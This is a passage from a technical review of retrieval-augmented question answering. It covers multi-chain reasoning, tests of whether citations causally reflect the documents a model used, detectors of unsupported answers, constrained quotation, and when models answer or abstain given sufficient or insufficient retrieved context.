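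A model must also be capable enough to benefit from several chains. With Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, MCR still beat the five-chain vote on every dataset. But MCR scored slightly lower with five chains than with one on both StrategyQA (62.7 versus 63.7) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (34.3 versus 35.1). Vicuna gave answers such as "Unknown" or "It depends" to more than 24% of the StrategyQA questions.

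Combining facts from different chains, as the meta-reasoner did in the Peyton example, was fairly rare. In 20% of cases on StrategyQA and 25% on Fermi, Yoran and colleagues found that the explanation had one sentence found in only one chain and another found in a different chain. They read 50 of these explanations from each dataset and judged that about a tenth were better than any single chain. The others paraphrased reasoning that one chain already contained. If those samples are representative, combining chains produced a better explanation for only 2 or 3% of the questions.

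The oracle scores suggest room for better selection, though the 94.4 on StrategyQA exaggerates it. When five yes/no answers disagree, one of them is almost always right, and even five coin flips would include the right answer 97% of the time. HotpotQA, where the oracle scored 68.0 and MCR 57.0, is a better guide because a chain is unlikely to name the right person or place by luck. A meta-reasoner could still exceed the oracle score, because it can write an answer that none of the chains gave.

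### What the explanation tests measured

Four of the paper's authors rated 600 explanations, 100 from each dataset except FEVEROUS. They rated 82% highly relevant, the top score, and gave fewer than 3% the bottom score. The share rated highly relevant ranged from 60% on Fermi to 97% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

Raters were told to give the top score only to explanations that were correct and contained all the relevant information, but they saw only the question and the explanation, not the retrieved text. On HotpotQA, 77% of explanations got the top score, but when the raters answered the questions from those explanations, their answers had an F1 of only 49.2. Some reference answers were outdated or wrong, but many of the highly rated explanations probably contained false claims. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the explanations were relevant than that they were true.

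Yoran and colleagues also tested what they call faithfulness, citing Jacovi and Goldberg. They asked whether a person given only the question and the explanation would give the same answer as the model. They used only explanations with the top score, since the others might not contain enough information. The raters' answers matched the model's in 90% of cases, or 95% excluding the Fermi dataset.

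This test shows that an explanation leads a reader to the model's answer. It does not show that evidence supports the explanation, because nobody compared it with a document. An explanation that wrongly gave a woman's first dose of zolpidem as 10 mg would pass, since the reader would also answer 10 mg. In some cases, agreement is nearly automatic because the explanation states the answer. In one worked example, the question is where Douglas Leiterman's wife was born. The explanation ends by stating that Beryl Fox was born in Winnipeg, Manitoba, which is also the answer given.

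The test does not establish causal faithfulness either. The meta-reasoner writes its explanation before its answer, so the explanation could well have influenced the answer. But the model could also have reached an answer first and written an explanation to fit it. Yoran and colleagues did not alter the explanation or the list to find out.

### Where 700 answers went wrong

Yoran and colleagues also examined 700 of MCR's errors by hand, 100 from each dataset. The shares below are averaged over the seven datasets and add up to more than 100% because an error could belong to more than one class.

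| Class | What happened | Average share | Highest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | The search found nothing relevant and the model invented an intermediate answer | 24% | 35% on 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| Valid answer | The answer was acceptable, but the question was ambiguous or the reference was outdated or wrong | 21% | 39% on 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| Decomposition | No chain had the necessary steps, or the model ignored a relevant snippet | 17% | 39% on Fermi |
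| Contradicting facts | The list contained both a true and a false statement, and the meta-reasoner went wrong | 15% | 24% on Bamboogle |
| Explanation | The list contained a correct explanation, but the meta-reasoner wrote a wrong one | 14% | 20% on StrategyQA and FEVEROUS |
| Answer | The explanation was correct, but the answer was not | 14% | 40% on QuaRTz |

Retrieval and decomposition errors happen before the meta-reasoner receives its input. A better meta-reasoner might recover from some of them by using its own knowledge when the input lacks a needed fact. The meta-reasoner itself makes the explanation and answer errors. Excluding valid answers, these made up 50% of errors on the datasets with implicit steps and 23% on those whose questions spell out the steps. Most errors on the second group came from failed searches or contradicting facts.

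The answer errors on QuaRTz are hard to reconcile with the test of explanations. MCR got about 18% of QuaRTz questions wrong, and in 40% of those errors, or about 7% of all questions, the explanation was correct. A person who read those explanations should have disagreed with the model, yet the raters' answers matched the model's 98.9% of the time on QuaRTz. The samples differed, and the raters may have judged explanations differently once they knew that an answer was wrong. Still, a correct explanation did not guarantee a correct answer, as with GPT-3's figures for Mount Fuji.

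One error with contradicting facts came from a question about the father of the "father of modern Hebrew". The chains agreed that this was Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, but one named his father as Abraham and another as Yehuda Leib. The meta-reasoner chose Abraham instead of the reference answer, Yehuda Leib. Because the list contained no evidence for either name, the meta-reasoner had to decide from parametric memory, as Yoran and colleagues point out, even though the system had run searches to avoid depending on that memory.

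### Showing the meta-reasoner the evidence

This problem arises because the standard list includes intermediate answers but not the snippets behind them, so an invented answer looks the same as one taken from Wikipedia. In the question about Douglas Leiterman's wife, two chains give her name as Beryl Fox and a third gives only "Mary". The third chain then searches for Mary's birthplace and finds the Herodian Kingdom of Judea, where the mother of Jesus was born. In a version of the example that includes the retrieved text, every snippet about Leiterman's wife names Beryl Fox. The snippets would have made the mistake obvious, but with the standard list the meta-reasoner has to infer it from the disagreement between the chains and the odd birthplace.

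The chain-writing prompt may even encourage unsupported answers. In the worked example about *Polish-Russian War*, the snippet for the second search does not name Żuławski's mother, but the prompt still gives the correct answer. This happened because Yoran and colleagues took the reasoning steps from the dataset and added snippets from their own searches. A model that follows this example could learn to fill gaps in the evidence from memory, and the meta-reasoner would receive these unsupported intermediate answers in the same form as supported ones.

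Yoran and colleagues tried a variant that replaced the intermediate answers with the retrieved snippets. This made the evidence visible, but the results were mixed.

| Dataset | With intermediate answers | With retrieved snippets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Fermi | 38.9 | 33.9 |
| QuaRTz | 81.6 | 76.2 |
| HotpotQA | 57.0 | 58.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 67.9 | 67.1 |
| Bamboogle | 66.5 | 67.4 |
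| FEVEROUS | 69.4 | 62.5 |

The snippets lowered the score on five datasets, by as much as 6.9 points on FEVEROUS, and raised it slightly on HotpotQA and Bamboogle. Yoran and colleagues suggest that the snippets were less relevant on questions with implicit steps. In one example, the search question is whether there is any reason to believe that Neanderthals could not have used arithmetic, and the search returns a passage about the vagueness of the term "species". Removing the intermediate answers also removed any sound reasoning they contained. Yoran and colleagues never gave the meta-reasoner both the snippets and the answers, so these results do not show that evidence is unhelpful.

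*SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) compared all three options, though for one chain at a time. Its model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, splits a question into steps and runs a search for each. It must support every intermediate answer with a sentence copied from a retrieved passage. The same model then reads five passages, along with notes of the intermediate answers, before giving a final answer. Removing the passages lowered F1 by 4.9 points on MuSiQue, 2.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 8.4 on HotpotQA. Removing the notes lowered it by 4.6 on MuSiQue, made no significant difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA and raised it by 1.9 on HotpotQA. Keeping both was the most reliable choice overall, and a natural next test would be to give both to a meta-reasoner with five chains.

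However, giving the model the evidence did not make it much better at choosing between attempts. Gu ran four attempts at each question, one of them a plain reading of the top five passages. When the answers differed, Gu gave Qwen3.5-9B each distinct answer, along with the sub-questions, intermediate answers and quoted sentences that led to it, and had the model pick one. This scored 59.8 on MuSiQue, against 59.6 for a majority vote, and the two methods did about equally well overall.

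A simple statistical model did better. It estimated the reliability of each attempt from features such as whether every step had an answer and whether the last step agreed with the final answer. If $r_i$ is the estimated reliability of attempt $i$, the method gives each answer the score

$$S(a) = 1 - \prod_{i:\,a_i = a} (1 - r_i)$$

and returns the answer with the highest score. Two attempts with a reliability of 0.3 that agree score 0.51, so they lose to a single attempt with 0.8. This rule scored 63.0 on MuSiQue. It was significantly better than the model's own choice on three of five datasets and about level on the other two. Removing the features that described the quotes did not lower accuracy, so the gain seems to have come mainly from whether an attempt was complete and consistent. Always picking the best attempt would have scored 69.6 on MuSiQue.

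Gu's result does not rule out a benefit from larger meta-reasoners. The experiments used only this small model, with its extended reasoning switched off, and the model had to pick an existing answer rather than write a new one from several chains.

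## Do citations show what the model used?

SupportChain requires the model to copy a sentence from a retrieved passage. This lets a reader check the answer, but it doesn't show that the model used the passage, because the model may have recalled the answer from training and then picked a sentence that agreed. The difference matters when the documents change. Suppose a model gives the dose of zolpidem as 10 mg and cites a 2012 leaflet. Replacing the leaflet with the updated label should correct the answer if the model took the dose from the leaflet, but a model that recalled the dose from training may keep answering 10 mg and cite the new label.

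### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the peer-reviewed version of their 2024 paper, set three conditions for a faithful citation:

1. The system retrieved the document and gave it to the model.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally affected the claim.

The definition requires both support and causal faithfulness, and citations added after the answer fail the causal part by design. In the example of the capital of Germany, suppose the model writes "Berlin" without any documents, and software then searches for a page that agrees. The page supports the answer but cannot have affected it, because the answer already existed. Other systems show the model some documents, let it answer, and then run a separate search for citations. That search could return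 a document the model used, but only by coincidence, because it looks for agreement with the answer and has no information about how the model reached it. Prompting the model to cite as it writes makes a faithful citation possible but does not guarantee one.

The same problem can arise without a search system. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) examines legal reasoning in which a model names a real and accurate authority, but the model's verdict does not depend on that authority. The paper calls for a causal test of this.

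Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. First, if someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or draw on something else. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. They ran only the second test because they judged that the first would require a better understanding of how models work internally.

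### Pasting a phrase into another document

The experiment used Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. Wallat and colleagues compressed it to four bits per weight so it would run on a single graphics processor. They took 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia, and gave the model five passages for each.

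Command-R+ attaches its citations to short phrases, with a median length of four tokens. The researchers pasted a cited phrase at the end of a different document, had the model answer again, and checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase. One question asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. After the researchers pasted "Carl Weathers" into a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage for the actor's name.

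The researchers pasted phrases into random documents retrieved for other questions, documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and documents it had cited for something else.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase returned in the new answer | Model cited the altered document | Share of returned phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
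| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's headline claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is based on 476 repeated phrases. For 273 of them, the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. Ordinary documents contain no such planted phrases, so the figure does not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) nevertheless presents it as a share of citations in current systems.

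The percentage also excludes answers in which the phrase did not reappear. Wallat and colleagues dropped these because they could not compare citations for a statement that had changed. The 273 citations are 39% of all 702 cases.

A new citation does not show where the answer came from, either. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations and added Nixon's speech. It may have read Weathers's name in the original documents and then cited every document containing it. Citing the speech would still be a mistake, but the answer would not have come from memory. The test is better evidence that matching words can lead the model to cite a document than that the model decided on its answer first.

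Another possible objection is that some altered documents did support the claim. If a passage already discusses the cast of *Rocky*, adding "Carl Weathers" may come close to stating that he was in it. To check, Wallat and colleagues had the model answer again in each case where it had cited an altered document, using only that document. It reproduced the statement in 18 of 116 cases with random documents, 57 of 273 with relevant but uncited documents, and 40 of 290 with documents cited for something else. When given all the originally cited documents, it did so in 35, 111 and 115 of those cases, respectively.

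They conclude that most of the altered documents did not contain the claim. The check is only moderately convincing, because the original documents, which should have contained the statement, also failed to reproduce it in most cases. Still, removing all 57 doubtful cases from the relevant but uncited group would leave 216 of 476, or 45%.

### Repeating the test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a smaller effect with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. On Natural Questions, the model then cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 sentences, or 14%. The rate was 15% and 9% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 3% on a set that used web pages.

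Several differences could explain the gap between 14% and 57%. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original citation, whereas Command-R+ could add another. They also kept answers whose wording had changed, comparing each original sentence with the closest one in the new answer. They object to dropping such answers because the four words returned in 60–74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything, so the return of a phrase shows only that the model repeated itself.

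Their main addition was a control that used the same documents without the planted words. This matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model had cited all 69 such passages before the planting and cited 58 of them somewhere in its new answer, so those 58 citations don't show that the planted words had an effect. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the same statement, so mistaking earlier citations for an effect of planting should not account for their 55%.

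Khan and Bhuyan pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman episode about the Joker, and the citation for Ledger's role as the Joker moved there from his own article. This example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because the edited summary comes close to saying that Ledger plays the Joker. But the citation also moved to passages from unrelated questions in 40 of 371 cases (11%), and it almost never did so without the planted words.

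They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. With the agents' own searches switched off, 13–15% of their citations on Natural Questions moved to the altered passage. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it rules out a large improvement from this training but not a small one.

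### Changing the fact itself

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a version of the test that Wallat and colleagues had left for future work. They took a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They classified the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it kept the original value, which no longer appeared in any passage. They discarded answers with neither value and excluded questions that contained the original value.

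The table shows results for 800 questions from ASQA, a factual dataset. The denominators include only answers that the test could classify.

| Model | Kept the original value | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

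The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a passage for 89–100% of the answers they kept from memory, about as often as for answers they took from the passages. None of the citations for answers from memory could support the answer, because the passages no longer contained the original value.

This is stronger causal evidence than a planted phrase, since it tests whether the answer depends on the documents. But it creates a conflict between the model's memory and the passages that is often absent in ordinary use. When the two agree, the model could rely on either, and the test can't show which it used. The rates also depend on how implausible the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the false one was 2 to 5 years away, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away.

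Small details of the set-up had large effects. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, and this omission roughly doubled the measured rates. A model could have read the original value in a title and appeared to recall it from memory.

Qwen2.5-14B also gave 140 answers of an unanticipated kind, which included both the false value and the original one and noted that the source seemed wrong. The table counts these as answers from the passages. Without them, the share from memory would be 56 of 280, or 20%. Such answers are arguably the most useful for a reader because they reveal the conflict.

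The three search agents date from 2025 and the other models from 2024, and none is a leading commercial model of 2026. The rise with size among the Qwen models suggests larger models may rely on memory more often, but the jump in objections at 14 billion parameters suggests they may also report more conflicts.

### Why removing a document is a weaker test

Some methods delete one document and leave the others unchanged. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores an answer's correctness, the match between its citations and the expected sources, and the effect of removing each document. The third score counts a change in either the answer or the citations. Removing a cited document always changes the citations, because the model can no longer cite it, so only a change in the answer is informative for that document.

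*The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score of this kind for a document $d$ and a claim $c$:

$$\text{CAS}(d, c) = \Pr(c \mid d \text{ present}) - \Pr(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

Suppose two leaflets give the dose as 10 mg. Removing either one may leave the probability of "10 mg" unchanged, so both would score zero even if the model had used them. The same can happen with a single leaflet if the model used it but could also have recalled the dose. Replacing 10 mg with another dose in every leaflet would avoid the problem, because the answer would change if it depended on them.

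Abbas and colleagues found that removing one passage at a time was a weak way to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or the passages. Its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.67 across the six models. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Comparing the model's probabilities at the exact token in dispute, with and without all the documents, worked better, with an average AUC of 0.79.

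Even that would produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 70% of answers from memory and wrongly flags 25% of the others, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.79 allows. If 82 of 1,000 answers come from memory, it will flag 57 of them and about 230 others, so only about one flag in five will be correct. Abbas and colleagues also note that the signal reflects what the model could answer from memory more than what it used. For example, a model may be able to produce a date from memory but still take it from the passage.

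Entailment models did no better than chance at detecting answers that came from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to language models choosing citations that agree with what they wrote. That is a good reason to expect failure in ordinary use, where a document can support an answer without having produced it. It does not explain their own result, because none of the altered passages contained the original value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the entailment model gave answers from memory a higher average support score (0.329) than answers from the passages (0.214). It missed plain contradictions between values, so it also failed to measure support.

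### Citing during or after writing

Despite the causal objection, adding citations after the answer is written can give better support. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods of each kind on four datasets, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B. They measured correctness by combining precision (the share of the system's citations that were right) with recall (the share of the right citations that the system found). Coverage was the share of expected citations that appeared in the answer.

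On ALCE, a set of open questions, the most elaborate method that added citations after writing reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, while its counterpart that cited while writing reached 37% and 21%. On scientific text, the two approaches performed about equally. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, citing while writing had higher correctness (94% against 75%) but much lower coverage (27% against 74%). The FEVER figures are hard to interpret because correctness is a combined score, and 94% would require recall of at least 89%, yet the paper defines recall in almost the same way as coverage, which was only 27%.

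Human evaluators judged every claim adequately supported by its citations in 78% of answers when the citations were added afterwards, and in 69% when they were written along with the answer. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants a document to check a claim against. But citing afterwards gives no assurance of causal faithfulness, so it will not help someone who needs to know whether correcting a document will correct the answer.

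Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should omit the citation or name its memory as the source. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, trained models to do something similar. Their system either copies an extract from a document or writes out what it recalls, with a confidence score. In training, they based that score on how often passages sampled from the model's memory contained the right answer.

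Labelling memory in this way warns readers that part of an answer has no outside source, but the model writes the label itself. Shen and colleagues measure whether the references support the answer, whether they are convincing and concise, and whether the confidence scores match the facts. These measures don't test whether the model used its memory where the label indicates.

### Detectors that use internal signals

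A detector with access to a model's internal activity learns to predict the labels in its training data, which may not record what the model used. *FACTUM* (2026) combines four scores that compare the parts of the network that read the input with the parts that recall stored knowledge. It improved AUC by up to 37.5% over earlier detectors at finding citations whose sources do not support the claim. Correct citations tended to have stronger signals from stored knowledge, so heavy use of memory was not a sign of a bad citation. Because FACTUM checks whether the source supports the claim, an answer recalled from memory would pass if the cited document supported it.

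Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built RAGLens, which estimates whether an answer goes beyond the evidence or contradicts it. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. RAGLens takes the strongest activation of each selected feature in an answer and adds up the features' effects to make its estimate. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, tended to become active on numbers and dates that the source did not contain, such as a person's age.

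On answers from two Llama 2 models, RAGLens had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90, better than every earlier detector in the comparison. It transferred unevenly to other datasets. With Llama2-7B, a detector trained on the varied RAGTruth dataset scored 0.80 on AggreFact, but one trained on AggreFact scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth.

Xiong and colleagues also had Llama2-7B revise 450 answers after showing it which words RAGLens had flagged. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of answers containing unsupported material fell from 37.8% to 34.2%. Human annotators read 45 of the answers and found unsupported material in 32 before revision (71.1%) and 25 after (55.6%). RAGLens can help reduce unsupported material somewhat, but its labels do not show whether the model relied on a document for claims that the document supports.

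### Forcing exact quotations

*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes CHyD, a method that controls the wording of quotations while the model writes. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. CHyD then sets the probability of a token to zero unless it continues an exact passage from the documents or closes the bracket. If the model has written "August 2," inside the bracket and the only matching text continues with "1955", it can write "1955" or end the quotation, but not write another year.

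In tests with three models, 98.1–100% of CHyD's quotations appeared word for word in the documents. The few failures probably occurred when the model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which did not trigger the restriction. Without the restriction, only 37.1% of Mistral-Nemo's quotations were exact on the medical dataset MESAQA. CHyD took about 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per answer on that dataset, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 seconds for unrestricted quotation.

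A model can quote a source exactly and still choose the wrong passage. On aeronautics questions, all of Qwen3-4B's quotations with CHyD were exact, but only 40.0% exactly matched the reference answer, compared with 39.7% without CHyD. Exact matching is a strict measure, since one extra word counts as a failure, but the small difference shows how little CHyD helped the model choose the right passage. Signé and colleagues similarly distinguish faithful extraction from faithful reasoning, and claim a guarantee only for extraction.

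CHyD makes the words inside the brackets depend on the documents, which is a narrow kind of causal faithfulness, but memory can still determine which words the model copies. A model that recalls 10 mg as the dose of zolpidem could open a bracket and copy "10 mg" from the updated label, where it is an allowed dose for men. The quotation would be exact, but it would not support the same dose for a woman.

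## When the retrieved text does not contain the answer

CHyD can make a model copy its quotations from a document, but the document may not contain the answer. If none of the retrieved text gives a dose of zolpidem for women, a model restricted to that text should abstain (decline to answer). In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information to answer them, then counted the models' right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

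### Relevant text and sufficient text

They define a question $Q$ with retrieved text $C$ as having sufficient context if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, but it doesn't have to be true. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it on live questions.

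*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example of text that is relevant but insufficient. The question is which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage explains that a 404 error appears when someone mistypes an address or a page has moved. A search could easily rank this passage highly because it is about the right error, but it doesn't mention a laboratory. A passage that places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient.

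Joren and colleagues also count text as sufficient when the answer requires combining up to four linked facts, as long as the links are in the text. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Inconclusive or contradictory text counts as insufficient.

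The 2012 zolpidem leaflet is sufficient context for the question about a woman's first dose because it states a dose, even though that dose is out of date. Sufficient context therefore allows a model to give a supported answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

### An automatic labeller

Joren and colleagues labelled questions in bulk by prompting Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example. The model lists the steps needed to reach an answer, works through them and then labels the text as sufficient or insufficient. It was right on 93.0% of 115 difficult questions that people had labelled. Its precision and recall imply eight mistakes, with four insufficient texts labelled sufficient and four sufficient texts labelled insufficient. With so few questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 87% and 96%.

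An entailment model was only 82.6% accurate, even though it was given the reference answer. It recognised 72.6% of the sufficient texts. One reason is that a text can support a plausible answer other than the reference, for example when two people share a name.

Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label whether the context in three datasets was sufficient to answer each question. Gemini labeled it sufficient for 77.4% of 452 questions from FreshQA, which has questions whose answers can change over time and supporting web pages supplied by its creators. The share was 44.6% on MuSiQue, even though it supplies 20 passages per question, and about 44% on HotpotQA. Models' low scores on such datasets may therefore partly reflect missing information.

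### What happened to abstentions

The main experiments used models from mid-2024, now several generations old. Retrieval reduced abstentions from 84.1% of questions to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A large drop is not necessarily bad, since Gemini abstained on every FreshQA question without retrieval, and most of those questions had sufficient context once the web pages were added.

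Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% incorrectly with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

Two other factors could explain part of the increase. Questions for which the text is insufficient may be harder than average, and the main prompt for answering from retrieved text instructed models to finish with "The answer is:" without mentioning that they could abstain.

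A test of two smaller models reduces the second problem, because it invited them to reply "I don't know" both with and without retrieval. An earlier version of the study, *Sufficient Context* (2024), gives these results as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Dataset | Retrieval | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MuSiQue | No | 2.8 | 20.8 | 76.4 |
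| Llama 3.1 8B | MuSiQue | Yes | 19.6 | 26.8 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | No | 18.8 | 24.2 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | Yes | 36.8 | 22.8 | 40.4 |
| Mistral 7B | MuSiQue | No | 6.6 | 63.6 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | MuSiQue | Yes | 28.8 | 59.4 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | No | 32.0 | 60.4 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6 | 44.2 | 9.2 |

With retrieval, models abstained less often in three of the four comparisons but gave more wrong answers in only one, Llama on MuSiQue. These figures combine questions with sufficient and insufficient context, so improvement on questions with sufficient context could hide a rise in errors on the others.

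### Errors with sufficient context

Models did much better when the text was sufficient. Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) put the improvement at 20 to 40 percentage points in slides also titled *Sufficient Context*. But when the large models did not answer correctly, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Claude was an exception on the 115 human-labelled questions, where it abstained more often than it answered wrongly.

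Some of these errors occurred because models failed to combine facts or do arithmetic. Others occurred because the retrieved text disagreed with the dataset's reference answer. The error rate with sufficient context therefore measures correctness and overstates how often models depart from the text. Joren and colleagues could not identify the cause of a substantial number of the errors.

### How a model can be right on insufficient context

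The large models also correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context. Parametric memory probably explains some of these answers, since GPT-4o answered 48.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly without retrieval. However, Joren and colleagues still found many correct answers after they removed the questions that a model could answer without documents.

Sometimes the retrieved text supplied one fact and the model supplied another from its training. One question was about the role that an actress who starred in *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The text named the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model had to supply the role. A model can also guess correctly. It has an even chance on a yes/no question, and it may happen to pick the intended meaning of an ambiguous question.

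Labelling mistakes probably explain little of this on HotpotQA. If Gemini made errors there at the same rate as on the 115 test questions, about 5% of the texts it labelled insufficient would be sufficient. All three large models answered correctly with at least 35% of the texts labelled insufficient.

These answers are correct, but the retrieved text does not fully support them. Many therefore also broke the prompt's instruction to use only the search results.

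### Tracing the problem to single facts

Elchafei and colleagues split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into about 35,000 facets, or sub-questions about single facts. On 42.3% of HotpotQA facets, models succeeded only when they could use their memory, which the researchers interpreted as models overriding good evidence. This pattern was also common on the medical questions, though less so. The researchers classified only 5.8% of HotpotQA facets and 7.0% of medical facets as retrieval failures.

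A worked example from Elchafei and colleagues suggests a different interpretation. One facet is to identify the Oklahoma player who played in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American college football game. The closest passage had a similarity score of 0.82. When told to use only the retrieved text, the model gave no answer, but with access to memory it correctly named Billy Vessels. They labelled this as overridden evidence, although their entailment model gave the answer a support score of 0.00.

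If the passages did not identify Vessels as a player in that game, the model was right to abstain, and it had no evidence to override. High similarity shows only that a passage is relevant, and the passage about mistyped addresses would probably also score well. Some of the "overridden" cases are therefore probably cases of insufficient context.

The share they attribute to failed retrieval also depends heavily on the model. On the medical facets, it was 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.2% for GPT-4o mini, with the same facets and search method. The search cannot have failed a hundred times as often for one model, so these categories partly reflect how each model responds. Splitting a question into facets is still useful because it can show which fact is missing, but a sufficiency label for each facet would make the cause of a failure clearer.

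### Deciding whether to answer

A system could abstain whenever the labeller finds the context insufficient, but it would lose the many answers that are right anyway. Joren and colleagues instead combine the label with the model's confidence in its answer. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, uses both to estimate the chance that the answer is right:

$$p = \sigma(w_0 + w_1 c + w_2 s)$$

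Here $c$ is the model's confidence, and $s$ is 1 for sufficient context and 0 for insufficient context. The weights $w$ come from past answers, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The system gives the answer if $p$ is above a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold generally makes the remaining answers more accurate but lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer.

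The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions:

| Retrieved text | Model's confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient | High | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| Sufficient | Low | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Insufficient | High | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Insufficient | Low | 30 | 6 | 24 |

Different rules for answering would give these results:

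| The system answers if | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 100% | 58 | 42 | 58% |
| The text is sufficient | 50% | 39 | 11 | 78% |
| Confidence is high, plus a typical third of the rest | 70% | 48 | 22 | 69% |
| The text is sufficient or confidence is high | 70% | 52 | 18 | 74% |
| The text is sufficient and confidence is high | 35% | 30 | 5 | 86% |

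At 70% coverage, using both signals gives four more right answers than using confidence alone. Compared with answering everything, it prevents 24 wrong answers but loses 6 right ones. Requiring both sufficient text and high confidence prevents another 13 wrong answers but loses 22 more right ones. This stricter rule is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about 1.7 right answers, as it may well be for drug doses.

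In the example, the combined rule at 70% coverage still gives 20 answers for which the text is insufficient. Someone who needs every answer to have support should require sufficient text, even though this loses 19 right answers.

In tests, adding the label to confidence improved Gemma's accuracy on HotpotQA by over 10% at the strictest thresholds. It improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the same dataset by over 5% at around 70% coverage, which means leaving about 30% of the questions unanswered. It did not improve Gemma's accuracy on MuSiQue, where the model's overall accuracy was only 18.4% and the regression gave the label no weight.

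The method also needs extra computation. To measure Gemma's confidence, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and had the model judge its answers repeatedly. For GPT-4o and Gemini, they reduced the computation by prompting each model for its two most likely answers and their probabilities.

They also replaced the Gemini labeller with FLAMe, a cheaper model with 24 billion parameters, which was 87.8% accurate on the 115 test questions. FLAMe reads the text in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and the system treats the text as sufficient if any one chunk is. This method can miss an answer that depends on facts in two chunks, which may be a particular problem on MuSiQue.

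### Training a model to abstain

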